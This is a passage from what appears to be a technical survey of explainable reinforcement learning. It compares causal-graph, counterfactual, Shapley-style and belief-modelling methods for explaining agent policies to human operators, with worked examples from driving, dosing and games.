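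With linear regression, this gave the right action 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and 83.8% in balancing a pole on a cart. Accuracy was between 68% and 70% for a car climbing a hill, a taxi and a lunar lander, and 56.9% for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. Neural networks were little more accurate and took 3.33 seconds to fit in StarCraft II, compared with 0.144 seconds for linear regression.

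The program never queries the policy. It assumes that the agent is trying to act optimally and will take the action with the largest effect. This assumption may work for a well-trained agent, but it does little to help an operator predict the policy's mistakes.

BipedalWalker was the hardest task because its actions are continuous. The policy sets a turning force for each of four joints, and each force can take any value within a range. An action influence model needs separate equations for each action, so it would need infinitely many. Even with ten settings per joint, there would be 10,000 actions, most of which would rarely or never occur in the training records. Drug doses and steering angles are also continuous, so this limitation affects much of the safety-critical work that operators supervise.

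### Distal explanations

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, begins with a study in which 30 people explained the behaviour of StarCraft agents in their own words. Many of the 240 explanations mentioned a later action that the present one made possible, such as training soldiers after building barracks. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For instance, water from a storm allows ice to form, and someone slips on the ice the next day.

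The researchers also acknowledged that the equations in an action influence model describe "the environment rather than the policy of the agent". They explain why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. The new method therefore combines three parts:

- a small decision tree, trained on recorded states and actions to imitate the policy;
- the hand-drawn graph, which supplies the chain from the action to the rewards;
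- a neural network that predicts which later action the present one will enable.

To answer a "why not" question, the program changes the values that the tree tests until the tree picks the other action. In one state, the agent has three barracks and builds a depot. Under the tree, it would build more barracks only if it had two or fewer, so the answer to "why not build barracks?" is that it already has enough. The action influence model's answer, for a slightly different state, was about depots. The questions also differ, because the tree shows what would change the choice and the causal equations show what the choice is good for.

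The tree also predicted the agent's actions better on every task. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Task | Action influence model, linear regression | Action influence model, best of three regressions | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 83.8 | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| Car climbing a hill | 69.7 | 69.7 | 88.7 |
| Taxi | 68.2 | 74.2 | 82.4 |
| Lunar landing | 68.4 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
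| BipedalWalker | 56.9 | 56.9 | 68.0 |
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 94.7 | 97.4 |

These gains come from imitating the policy directly. The causal graph doesn't affect the tree's predictions, but the program uses it to edit the explanation, removing any variable that the tree tests but the graph doesn't connect to the action. This makes explanations shorter and more sensible, but it could also hide a fault. If a car had learned to brake whenever it passed a certain advertisement, the tree might reveal this, but the program would delete the advertisement from the explanation because it has no causal connection with braking or collisions, and the operator would see only the sensible reasons.

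### Learning the graph from data

Distal explanations still require people to draw the causal graph, which Saulières names as the method's shortcoming. An expert can draw a graph of nine variables for a game, but may not know all the relevant effects in a power grid or a patient. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) instead use statistical tests to learn the graph from the agent's records.

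Each test takes one present variable and one variable from the next step. If the present variable doesn't help predict the later one once all the other present variables are known, the program draws no arrow between them. For a lunar lander with seven state variables, two engine controls and three outcomes (fuel use, crashing and coming to rest), this takes 90 tests. The method assumes that variables in the same step don't affect each other.

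Yu and colleagues handle continuous actions by fitting one model for all actions. In this model, a neural network gives each present variable a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on each later variable, and the weights change with the action. For a given action, the program keeps only the causal links with weights above a threshold. It then simulates several steps ahead using the agent's policy and highlights every path from the action to a reward.

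Yu and colleagues checked the graphs in an artificial environment they built with known causes and misleading correlations. Their method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% when they fitted a separate model for each action and 90.0% when they used the weights without the statistical tests. In a StarCraft task, using the weights alone suggested that supply depots multiply by themselves over time.

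A learned graph can only include effects that appear in the data. In the same StarCraft task, the agent had to produce as many soldiers as possible in 15 minutes. Its graph had no arrow from workers to money, although workers earn the money. Yu and colleagues concluded that the agent had not tried building enough workers to reveal the effect. An operator who knows the game could notice the missing arrow and see what the agent's experience lacked.

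But a missing arrow doesn't show that an outcome is unimportant to a policy, because the policy could select actions that lead to the outcome even if the tests failed to detect what causes it. The lunar lander's graph had no arrows leading to "coming to rest", again because the data contained too few informative cases. The data therefore don't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that coming to rest was not an important consideration in the agent's policy.

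The method also needs someone to divide the environment into meaningful variables. The StarCraft software provides hundreds, and the researchers reduced them to six.

### CausalXRL

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) deal with games in which an agent commands many units at once. They argue that labelling the arrows of a causal graph with actions reveals little in such games. An arrow from soldiers to the enemy base would always be labelled "attack", which a viewer can already see. Their graphs therefore connect strategic features, such as the number of barracks on each side, without linking each arrow to an action.

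Domain experts choose these features. In the strategy game MicroRTS, the policy receives 6,912 numbers describing a 16-by-16 map, and the experts replace them with counts of each type of unit. The program then builds the graph as follows:

1. It replays recorded games and stores the features each time they change.
2. For each pair of features, it fits a model that predicts the change in one from the present value of the other, together with the remaining features. The model adds up many small regression trees and gives a range of plausible values for each estimate.
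3. It compares the prediction when the possible cause is at its average with the prediction when it is one standard deviation higher. For yes-or-no features, it compares 0 with 1.
4. It draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimated effects are all above zero or all below it.

The result is a global graph for the whole set of games. To explain one moment, the program enters the current features into the same fitted models and labels each arrow with the size of its effect. In one position, the graph showed that more barracks would lead to more of the agent's ranged units, which would reduce the number of enemy heavy units. The agent then built a ranged unit, which destroyed an enemy heavy unit.

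The arrows represent causes only if the features include everything relevant that affects both of the variables an arrow connects, an assumption called conditional ignorability. Zhang and colleagues accept it on the grounds that the features include all relevant state variables. This is doubtful for MicroRTS, because the policy also receives each unit's position and health, which the counts omit. An enemy close to the base could both prompt the agent to build ranged units and make the enemy's own losses more likely. Zhang and colleagues met a similar problem and added elapsed time as a feature, because otherwise the program could connect events that merely tend to happen at the same stage of a game. In a hospital, the doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient would be a missing variable of this kind.

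The models also leave out the current value of the feature whose change they predict, even though the number of heavy units an enemy can lose depends on how many it has.

Whether some arrows appear depends on how strict the program is. When Zhang and colleagues widened the interval from 90% to 95%, five arrows disappeared from an example graph, and three more disappeared at 99%. Those three included both arrows between the agent's own heavy and ranged units, which the researchers interpret elsewhere as a trade-off in the agent's strategy.

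For the computational tests, Zhang and colleagues included the agent's action as a variable and predicted it from the features shown as its causes in the graph. The table compares these predictions with those of a linear model and a decision tree that use all the features. The last two columns compare the time needed to build the graph with the time taken by the faster of two general-purpose algorithms.

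| Task | Features | Linear model, % correct | Decision tree, % correct | CausalXRL, % correct | CausalXRL, seconds | Faster alternative, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Lunar landing | 8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Two-player Pong | 12 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| MicroRTS, reduced version | 14 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 0.5 | 7.4 |

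CausalXRL did best on three of the four tasks. But the test included only states in which the program had found at least one cause for the action. Its accuracy in other states is unknown, and an operator would get no explanation of the agent's choice there. We can't compare the 88.7% for lunar landing with the 72.8% for the distal method's tree, both because of this filter and because the tree imitated a different agent. The speed comparison leaves out Yu and colleagues' procedure, which needs only one test per pair of variables.

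Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as substitutes for the policy's behaviour, not as a record of its internal reasoning. Even as descriptions of behaviour, the strategic graphs combine the agent's habits with the rules of the game and the opponent's behaviour. An arrow from barracks to soldiers reflects both the rule that only barracks produce soldiers and the agent's habit of using its barracks. An arrow from the agent's units to the enemy's also reflects how the opponent tends to respond, and the opponent in these games was always the same program.

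### A model of the world or of the policy?

An explanation based on a causal model of the world can describe an action's effects correctly and still mislead an operator about the policy. Suppose a car has learned to brake on wet roads but ignores parked vans. When it brakes near a van on a wet street, an action influence model correctly shows that braking shortens the stopping distance and prevents a collision. But the operator may then expect the car to brake for vans on dry roads too, where it would hold its speed, and so trust the policy more in a situation where it fails.

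ExplainableSCM, one of da Costa Cunha and colleagues' own methods, trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, then ranks the features by how strongly they affect the prediction. When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, it correctly ranks the pole's angle above irrelevant variables. But the ranking comes entirely from the model of the environment, so a policy that ignored the angle could get much the same explanation as one that relied on it. The ranking therefore does not support the survey's claim that causal explanations faithfully reflect the agent's reasoning.

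Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, show that an agent's learned expectations can differ from what would really happen. They also prove that we can't, in general, recover these expectations from a trained agent's Q-values. In their example, two routes both end in a reward of 2, so the value of the starting point is 2 whichever route the agent has learned to take.

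They solve this by recording the expectations during training. Each time the program updates a Q-value, it makes a matching update to a "belief map", which stores how often the agent expects to reach each later state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its reward and adding the results gives the Q-value. For the car that holds its speed past the van, the map would contain 0.045 expected collisions (5%, discounted by 0.9). At −100 each, these produce the −4.50 in the collision part of its Q-value.

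Yau and colleagues used a belief map to find a mistaken expectation in a blackjack agent trained on a small, fixed set of games. The agent stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated the risk of going over 21. Simulating the game forward with a causal model of the world would not reveal this error, because the simulation gives the real odds rather than the agent's estimate. The map matches the Q-values exactly for agents that store their values in a table, but for neural networks the evidence comes only from experiments.

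Two theoretical results limit the objection. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Richens and Everitt, proves that any agent that can solve a decision task robustly as conditions change must have learned a causal model of how its data arise. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover the environment's true dynamics from the policy of a sufficiently general agent. For such agents, a good model of the world would also capture much of what they have learned. But the 2024 proof doesn't apply where the policy is not robust, which is where an operator most needs an explanation. The 2025 paper also distinguishes the true dynamics it recovers from the agent's own picture of the world.

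Other researchers have tried to link the causal model more closely to the policy. When Yu and colleagues train an agent inside their learned causal model, the same model shapes the policy and explains it, with little loss in performance. But the policy is still a separate neural network and may not use every effect in the model. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses human-labelled concepts to shape the causal effects inside a network, and presents this as a complement to causal models of the environment.

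*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) presents a causal model of the calculation that produces the policy. The model's variables include the rewards, the probabilities of each next state and the value of each state, and its output is the chosen action. If a self-driving car stops behind a truck, the method can search for the inputs to the calculation that caused the car to stop. This explains why the car stopped even if its estimates are wrong. The method is exact when the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead using an explicit model of its task. Most trained networks have no such model, so explaining their policies this way would require approximations.

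In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add small random changes to a finished policy's continuous actions, record the effect on the total reward, and fit a model with a single summary cause. Because the changes are random, no hidden variable can influence them, and nobody has to draw a causal graph. One policy for swinging a pendulum upright did better clockwise than anticlockwise. The physics is the same in both directions, so a model of the pendulum alone would not have revealed this weakness. Another policy often let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the analysis correctly indicated which way it should have pushed.

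For a drug-dosing or driving policy, engineers would have to make these random changes in a simulator. The method also explains success and failure over many episodes, so an operator could use it to learn a policy's weaknesses beforehand, but not to find out why the policy made a particular decision.

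## Asking what would have happened under another action or state

After an accident, investigators usually ask whether a different action would have prevented it. To answer, they have to hold the circumstances of that accident fixed, including the ones that arose by chance.

Suppose the car passes the parked van at 50 km/h on the wet road and hits a pedestrian. An investigator runs the simulator at 48 km/h to see whether that would have been slow enough. About 95 of 100 runs end without a collision, but only because whether a pedestrian steps out is randomized again in each run. In the accident, the pedestrian did step out. By the made-up equation for stopping distance on a wet road, a car at 48 km/h needs 34.6 m to stop. The car had only 30 m, so it would still have hit the pedestrian. At 40 km/h it would have stopped in time.

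An operator can use the simulator runs to predict what will happen the next time a car passes a van. The calculation that keeps the pedestrian is a counterfactual, which an investigator can use to estimate what would have changed in this particular case.

### When the chance events are hidden

In medicine, the chance events that affect an outcome often can't be observed. Suppose 70% of patients with an infection recover on a low dose of a drug and 80% recover on a high dose. A policy recommends the low dose and the patient dies. Rerunning a simulator with the high dose gives an 80% chance of recovery, but that figure is for a new patient. This patient's death is evidence that the infection was unusually hard to treat, so their chance of recovering on the high dose was probably lower than 80%.

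How much the high dose would have helped depends on how patients differ. The table shows three possibilities, with made-up numbers.

| Share of patients who | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover on either dose | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Recover only on the high dose | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Recover only on the low dose | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Die on either dose | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| **Recover on the low dose, in all** | **70%** | **70%** | **70%** |
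| **Recover on the high dose, in all** | **80%** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Chance that the high dose would have saved this patient** | **33%** | **67%** | **100%** |

In model 1, for example, 30% of patients die on the low dose, and a third of those would have recovered on the high dose. Each patient receives only one dose, so even an unlimited trial could measure only the recovery rates, 70% on the low dose and 80% on the high dose. Those rates are consistent with the high dose saving anywhere from 33% to 100% of the patients who die on the low dose.

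### Decision processes as causal models

To calculate counterfactuals for a policy, researchers write its decision process as a structural causal model, a set of equations that say how each variable arises from others:

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)  and  Aₜ = π(Sₜ)

Here Sₜ is the state at time t, Aₜ is the action that the policy π chooses, and Uₜ stands for all the chance events in that step. Together, these three determine the next state. In the dosing example, Uₜ determines which of the table's first four rows the patient belongs to.

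To compute a counterfactual, a program first finds which values of the random variable Uₜ are consistent with what happened. It then replaces the action and recalculates the next state using only those values. For a longer episode, it repeats the calculation at each time step. The counterfactual history then matches the real one until the actions differ. A new simulation may diverge earlier because it draws Uₜ from its original distribution.

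The equations need a particular function f, but many functions produce the same probabilities. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible outcomes, of which outcome 2 occurred.

| Outcome | Probability under the action taken | Probability under the other action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
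| 2 (occurred) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

One function that fits these probabilities implies that the other action would certainly have led to outcome 3, and another implies that it would certainly have led to outcome 4. Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the other action makes it less likely but doesn't change the probability of outcome 2.

Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers by assuming counterfactual stability. Under this assumption, a different outcome can replace the observed one only if the new action or state multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. In the table, only outcome 4 meets this condition.

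Their Gumbel-max model is one function that satisfies the assumption. For each possible next state j, it draws a random number gⱼ from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The next state is the one with the highest value of

log P(j | state, action) + gⱼ

The probabilities change under another action, but the random numbers stay the same. A program can find random numbers that fit what happened by drawing many sets and discarding those that would have produced a different outcome. For the four outcomes above, the model gives a 77% chance that outcome 2 would still have occurred and a 23% chance of outcome 4.

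For the patient, the Gumbel-max model gives 33%, the same as model 1. With only two outcomes, stability implies that nobody who recovers on the low dose would have died on the high dose. This could be false if the high dose is toxic for some people, and we could not tell from records of doses and outcomes. Oberst and Sontag state that data alone cannot distinguish their model from any other with the same probabilities.

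### Using counterfactuals to find a bad policy

A counterfactual can help an operator even when it is wrong. Oberst and Sontag showed this with a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Simulated doctors treated 1,000 patients with antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. The researchers then hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, estimated a decision process from the remaining data, and trained a policy on it.

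The new policy performed worse than the doctors, but it looked better under two standard methods of evaluating it from existing data, and also in the average over counterfactuals. The individual counterfactuals were more useful because a doctor can check them against the patient's chart. In about 10% of the cases, the patient had died but the model predicted that the new policy would most likely have saved them.

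In one case, all five counterfactual histories ended with the patient leaving hospital soon after the policy stopped treatment. The chart showed that the patient's glucose was dangerously low at the time. The estimated model did not include glucose, and it had learned that patients whose other vital signs are normal usually go home when treatment stops. A reviewer who saw this would have good reason to distrust the policy, even though the average had made it look trustworthy.

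### Ranges instead of single answers

Gumbel-max can also give odd answers. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a small example in which a state could have occurred but did not, yet the Gumbel-max model raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.65 in the counterfactual. They argue that failing to observe a possible outcome should not make it more likely.

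They therefore calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all causal models that fit the data. With no further assumptions, the range in their example runs from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. When they add stability and a rule against the kind of increase they object to, the range narrows to a single value, 0.60. A program can then look for the actions with the best worst-case return. The calculation was 4 to 251 times faster than with Gumbel-max. But the two assumptions that narrow the range are as untestable as the one they replace.

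The ranges also assume that the probabilities are known, but engineers estimate them from limited data. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) account for this uncertainty in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. In the dosing example, suppose each recovery rate could be off by five percentage points. Both rates might then be 75%, and the high dose might have saved none of the patients who died on the low one. Without further assumptions, the range widens from 33–100% to 0–100%.

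The method searches for the smallest set of changes to the actions taken that would have achieved a chosen expected return under every model in the range. A hospital reviewing a death could use it to separate the decisions that clearly mattered from those that mattered only under a favourable assumption. If no set of changes qualifies, the records and assumptions are too weak to support a firm conclusion.

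### MeanRESP

An operator may instead want to know what would have changed the policy's choice. If the policy always picks the same action in a given state, this question is easier to answer, because the program can alter the state and run the policy again. But a state with many features can be altered in many ways, so the program needs a way to rank the alterations.

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) extend their earlier causal model of how a planner arrives at its policy in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, and add a ranking algorithm, MeanRESP. It can search for four types of causes: features of the current state, rewards, the probabilities of moving between states, and the values of future states. It tests a feature by changing the state while keeping the policy fixed, and tests a reward or probability by recalculating the policy while keeping the state fixed. A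 trained network usually contains no explicit rewards or probabilities, so only the first type of explanation makes sense for it.

In a test with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal before it broke down, the types of explanation gave different information. In one position, the robot turned left mainly because it had little time left before failure. In another, the explanation by rewards exposed a design fault. When a repair lost the robot a point, the rewards at two goals caused it to turn left. When a repair earned points instead, only one of those rewards did, because the robot could collect points by repairing itself repeatedly and would never go on to the other goal.

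MeanRESP explains only the policy's choices. For the patient who died on the low dose, it could show why the policy recommended that dose, but not whether the high dose would have saved them.

#### Responsibility

The algorithm uses a formal definition of cause. A feature is a cause of an action if changing it would change the action, possibly after changing some other features as well. Changing those other features must not be enough to change the action by itself. If W is the set of other features, the responsibility of the cause is

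ρ = 1 / (1 + |W|)

A feature has a responsibility of 1 if changing it alone can change the action, and ½ if one other feature must change too. MeanRESP averages this score over many possible changes, so a feature also scores higher if more of its alternative values would change the action.

Nashed and colleagues show that their causal analysis is exact for planners that look a limited number of steps ahead, if all quantities take discrete values. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so they also offer a version that samples combinations at random. For planners with long horizons, a further approximation keeps only the most influential future states at each step.

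Sampling never labels a feature as a cause when it isn't one, because the score rises only when the program finds a change that meets the definition. It can miss a cause, but for a feature with responsibility ρ, the chance of this after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With 100 samples, that bound is 0.6% for a responsibility of 0.05 and 37% for 0.01. The chance that the estimated score is off by more than a given amount also shrinks exponentially with more samples, but more slowly when there are many features. These guarantees cover only the sampling, not whether the features describe the situation well or whether the altered states could occur.

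#### Where MeanRESP and Shapley values disagree

For a single feature, the average in MeanRESP is close to a Shapley value. The main difference is that MeanRESP gives less weight to cases in which many other features have changed.

Suppose a car brakes if the van is less than 90 m away and the road is wet or it is dark. The car records distance in ten bands of 10 m, up to 100 m. It is now close to the van on a wet road in the dark, so it brakes. To compare the causes, a program sets zero, one or two other features to random values, then sets the feature being tested to a random value. The table shows how often that last change stops the car from braking.

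| Other features changed | Distance | Wet road | Weight in Shapley value | Weight in MeanRESP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| One | 10% | 12.5% | 1 | ½ |
| Two | 7.5% | 22.5% | 1 | ⅓ |
| **Shapley value** | **0.092** | **0.117** | | |
| **MeanRESP score** | **0.058** | **0.046** | | |

Each score is the average of the three weighted percentages. The wet road has the higher Shapley value, but distance has the higher MeanRESP score. (Darkness has the same scores as the wet road.)

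If the road were dry, the car would still brake because of the dark. Of the three features, only distance could change the decision on its own, and only if the van were in the farthest band. An operator who asks what small change would make the car hold its speed should therefore prefer the MeanRESP ranking. The Shapley ranking is more informative about situations that differ from this one in several ways.

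Nashed and colleagues also state that a feature's Shapley value is never lower than its responsibility, but their proof overlooks cases where changing a feature restores the original action. For example, if a policy acts only when two yes-or-no sensors agree, and both read "yes", each sensor has a Shapley value of 0.25 but a responsibility of about 0.31. An operator therefore can't rely on one score as a limit on the other.

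The comparison covered 60 states from each of four tasks: lunar landing, motorway driving, a taxi and blackjack. On average, the methods' lists of top causes differed by about 10–20%. Two versions of MeanRESP, based on different definitions of cause, sometimes agreed less with each other than with Shapley values, so the choice of definition can matter as much as the choice between the two families of methods.

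### Counterfactual Shapley values

Shapley values can also divide the advantage of one action over another, as they did for braking over holding speed at the parked van. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, call the results counterfactual Shapley values. One version divides the difference in Q-value between the best action and an alternative, and another uses the values of the states the two actions lead to. In a three-by-three grid with the goals on the right, the best move is always to the right. In two squares on the left edge, ordinary Shapley values for this move give the row 3.2 and 4.3, and the column 7.8 and 6.8. The advantage of moving right over the second-best move is 2 in both squares, and the column gets all of it. This better explains why moving right is best, because the row adds equally to the value of both moves.

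Shi and colleagues hide features by training a new policy for every subset of features. Beechey and colleagues avoid this in SVERL because a new policy may not share the original's faults. With 16 features, retraining would also require 65,536 policies.

Some results are hard to reconcile with the definition. In a taxi task, the credits for picking up the passenger rather than taking one of the other actions add up to −5.7. The paper assumes that knowing no features has a value of zero. Under that assumption, the total should equal the advantage of the best action, which cannot be negative. The tests also cover only small grids, games and a pendulum. They use only fully trained policies that choose the best action, so they do not show whether the explanations would help an operator recognise a policy's mistakes.

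Here, "counterfactual" means only "another action". A Q-value is an average over future chance events, so comparing two actions' Q-values is like comparing the average results of two sets of simulator runs. In the accident with the pedestrian, this comparison would show why braking was the better choice on average, but not whether braking would have prevented that collision.

### AXIS

The methods so far need someone to decide which features or actions to change. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, in which a language model makes this choice. The model queries a driving simulator and writes an explanation from the results.

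The design follows a psychological theory that people look for causes by imagining similar situations and noticing which factors accompany the event. The language model has four commands, which let it add a vehicle, remove one, change one's behavior from a chosen moment onward, or query what one was doing at a given time. After each simulation, a program turns the result into text and the model revises its explanation. The process ends when the model decides it has enough information, or after ten rounds.

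In one case, a user asks why a car moved into the left lane. When the model simulates the scene without a vehicle that had cut in front of the car, the car stays in its lane. When it keeps that vehicle but forces the car to stay in its lane, safety and efficiency fall. It also finds that a third vehicle, which was giving way, had no influence. The explanation is that the car changed lanes because the vehicle in front would have slowed it down.

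AXIS can rerun a simulation from a chosen moment, but it has no step for inferring the chance events that followed in the original run. This matters little if the simulator is nearly deterministic, but it could mislead an accident investigator if the outcome depended on chance.

#### Tests in ten driving scenarios

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. In five scenarios, everyone drove sensibly; in two, another vehicle behaved irrationally; and in three, a vehicle was hidden from view. They used five language models and compared each model's explanations with and without access to the simulator. The paper's results include o4-mini, but its list of models has o1 instead.

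They inspected the explanations themselves and checked how results varied with the model and the number of rounds. Another language model, Claude 3.5, did the scoring in place of people. It rated from 1 to 5 how satisfying each explanation was and how well it matched an expert's. It also used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. The table shows each score without and then with the simulator.

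| Language model | Match with expert | Preference | Goal predicted correctly | Next action predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
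| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, the judge predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions correctly. AXIS explanations from four models helped the judge predict goals, but the evidence for next actions is mixed, and the judge did slightly worse with two models' AXIS explanations than with none. Most of the prediction scores have a standard error of about ten percentage points, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

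The gains in the first two columns are probably too high. For AXIS, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the explanation from the round the judge rated best on preference and match with the expert. An operator would not have those ratings and would see only the final explanation. The researchers also used three of the ten scenarios to decide what information to include in the prompts.

The explanations were good when everyone drove sensibly. When a vehicle drove irrationally, the models mostly left this out of their explanations, because they treated all vehicles as obeying the rules and never ran a simulation in which one broke them. In scenarios with a hidden vehicle, the models either missed it or treated all the other vehicles as hidden. In one of these scenarios, a car stops because another car with right of way is also stopping, which suggests that something is coming from behind a building.

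AXIS was least reliable when another driver did something unexpected or a vehicle was out of sight, which is when an operator supervising a car most needs help. Newer language models may generate better questions, but an explanation can still include only causes that the model has tested, and the model may misstate the results.

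## Fitting explanations to what the operator believes

Suppose the car drives towards a mattress in the road without slowing down, because it brakes only for objects it recognises. Two operators ask why it isn't braking. The first knows this rule but assumed that the car could recognise a mattress, so "The car doesn't recognise the mattress" answers the question. The second already knows that the car can't recognise a mattress but thought it braked for every obstacle, so this operator needs to hear the rule.

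An explainer that can tell these operators apart needs theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. This includes recognising when another person's belief is false. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper that asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Explanation software can represent a person's mental states with something as simple as a list of probabilities.

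### Correcting a belief step by step

Fitting an explanation to an operator takes four steps:

1. Represent the operator's beliefs about the policy.
2. Find where these beliefs differ from what the policy does.
3. Choose the explanation that should correct most of the difference.
4. Update the representation after the operator has seen the explanation, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose an operator gives a probability of 0.7 to "the car brakes for every obstacle" and 0.3 to "the car brakes only for objects it recognises". The second rule is correct. The explainer can show a clip of the car failing to brake for a mattress. The operator thinks this would happen with probability 0.2 under the first rule, perhaps because of a sensor fault, and 0.8 under the second. Bayes' rule multiplies each belief by the matching probability, giving 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Dividing both by their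 sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.37 for the first rule and 0.63 for the second.

The table compares this clip with two others, again with made-up numbers.

| Clip | Probability if it brakes for every obstacle | Probability if it brakes only for recognised objects | Belief in the correct rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for a pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Brakes late for a half-hidden bicycle | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
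| Does not brake for a mattress | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

The pedestrian clip does not change the operator's belief because it fits both rules equally well. The mattress clip is the best choice for this operator, and a second clip like it would raise the operator's belief in the correct rule to 0.87. For an operator whose belief in that rule was already 0.95, the first mattress clip would add only about 0.04.

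### Finding out what people believe about a policy

An explainer can't observe an operator's beliefs directly, so *PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar) infers them from short quizzes. In each question, the person sees a robot in some situation and predicts what it will do next. The program starts with a set of candidate policies that the person might have in mind and picks the questions whose answers best tell those policies apart. It then chooses examples of the robot's behaviour that should most increase the person's belief in the true policy.

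The program also allows for misunderstanding. It initially assumes a 50% chance that a person understands an example, and later replaces this with the person's share of correct quiz answers. With a 50% chance, the mattress clip would raise the estimated belief in the correct rule from 0.30 to 0.47, compared with 0.63 if the person were certain to understand it.

With simulated users, about three quizzes of four questions were enough for an acceptable estimate, but real people's beliefs were harder to infer. Qian and colleagues described to 33 participants how a robot chose its goals, then checked whether the program could identify the policy each had been told about. In a rescue task with 24 candidate policies, it identified the exact policy for 12 people and a nearly identical one for 7. In a navigation task with 32 candidates, it identified the exact policy for 2 people and a nearly identical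 one for 12. Part of the difficulty came from the test itself, because participants on average answered only about 6 of 12 navigation questions in line with the description, so many of them probably didn't hold the beliefs the researchers assumed they did.

In a second study, 30 students learned how a robot behaved and then had to relearn it after a "software update". Half received examples fitted to their quiz answers. This half later scored 86% at ranking the robot's goals in the navigation task and 88% in the rescue task, compared with 71% and 77% for those who received standard examples. An operator could also have to relearn a policy's behavior whenever engineers retrain it. The quizzes take time, so the method suits training before a shift better than decisions that have to be made in seconds.

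### A formal definition

Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, define an explanation by its effect on the listener's beliefs. A statement α explains a fact β to person i if

[α]ᵢ (Bᵢβ ∧ ¬Bᵢ⊥)

Here Bᵢβ means that i believes β, [α]ᵢ means "after i revises their beliefs to include α", and ⊥ is a contradiction. After the revision, the person must believe β without believing a contradiction. If β is "the car will not brake for the mattress", the rule about recognised objects explains it to the second operator but not to the first.

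In their example, rain has come through a hole in a roof and left the floor wet. Mary tells Bob, who knows about the hole, that it rained, and tells Tom, who knows about the rain, that there is a hole.

Many older logical definitions require an explanation to be consistent with what the listener already believes. That rules out the most useful explanations for an overconfident operator, who has to give up a belief such as "it brakes for every obstacle". Shvo and colleagues therefore include belief revision in their definition. They also define a discrepancy as a statement that one person believes and another believes to be false. An explainer that detects a discrepancy can offer an explanation before anyone asks, which matters for safety because an operator who wrongly trusts a policy may see no reason to ask.

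The definition does not require α to be true. If Mary told Bob that Tom had poured water on the floor, that would also explain the wet floor to him. Shvo and colleagues treat truthfulness as a separate condition, which requires only that the explainer believe the statement.

### Model reconciliation

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati developed a related approach, called model reconciliation, for robots that plan with an explicit model of their task. The robot's plan is the best one under its own model, but may look wrong under the model that a person attributes to it. The explanation is a set of changes to the person's model, preferably the smallest, that makes the plan the best one there too. For example, if a rescue robot takes a detour because rubble blocks the corridor, it only needs to mention the rubble. The person may also be wrong about the robot's battery, but correcting that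 would not help explain the detour.

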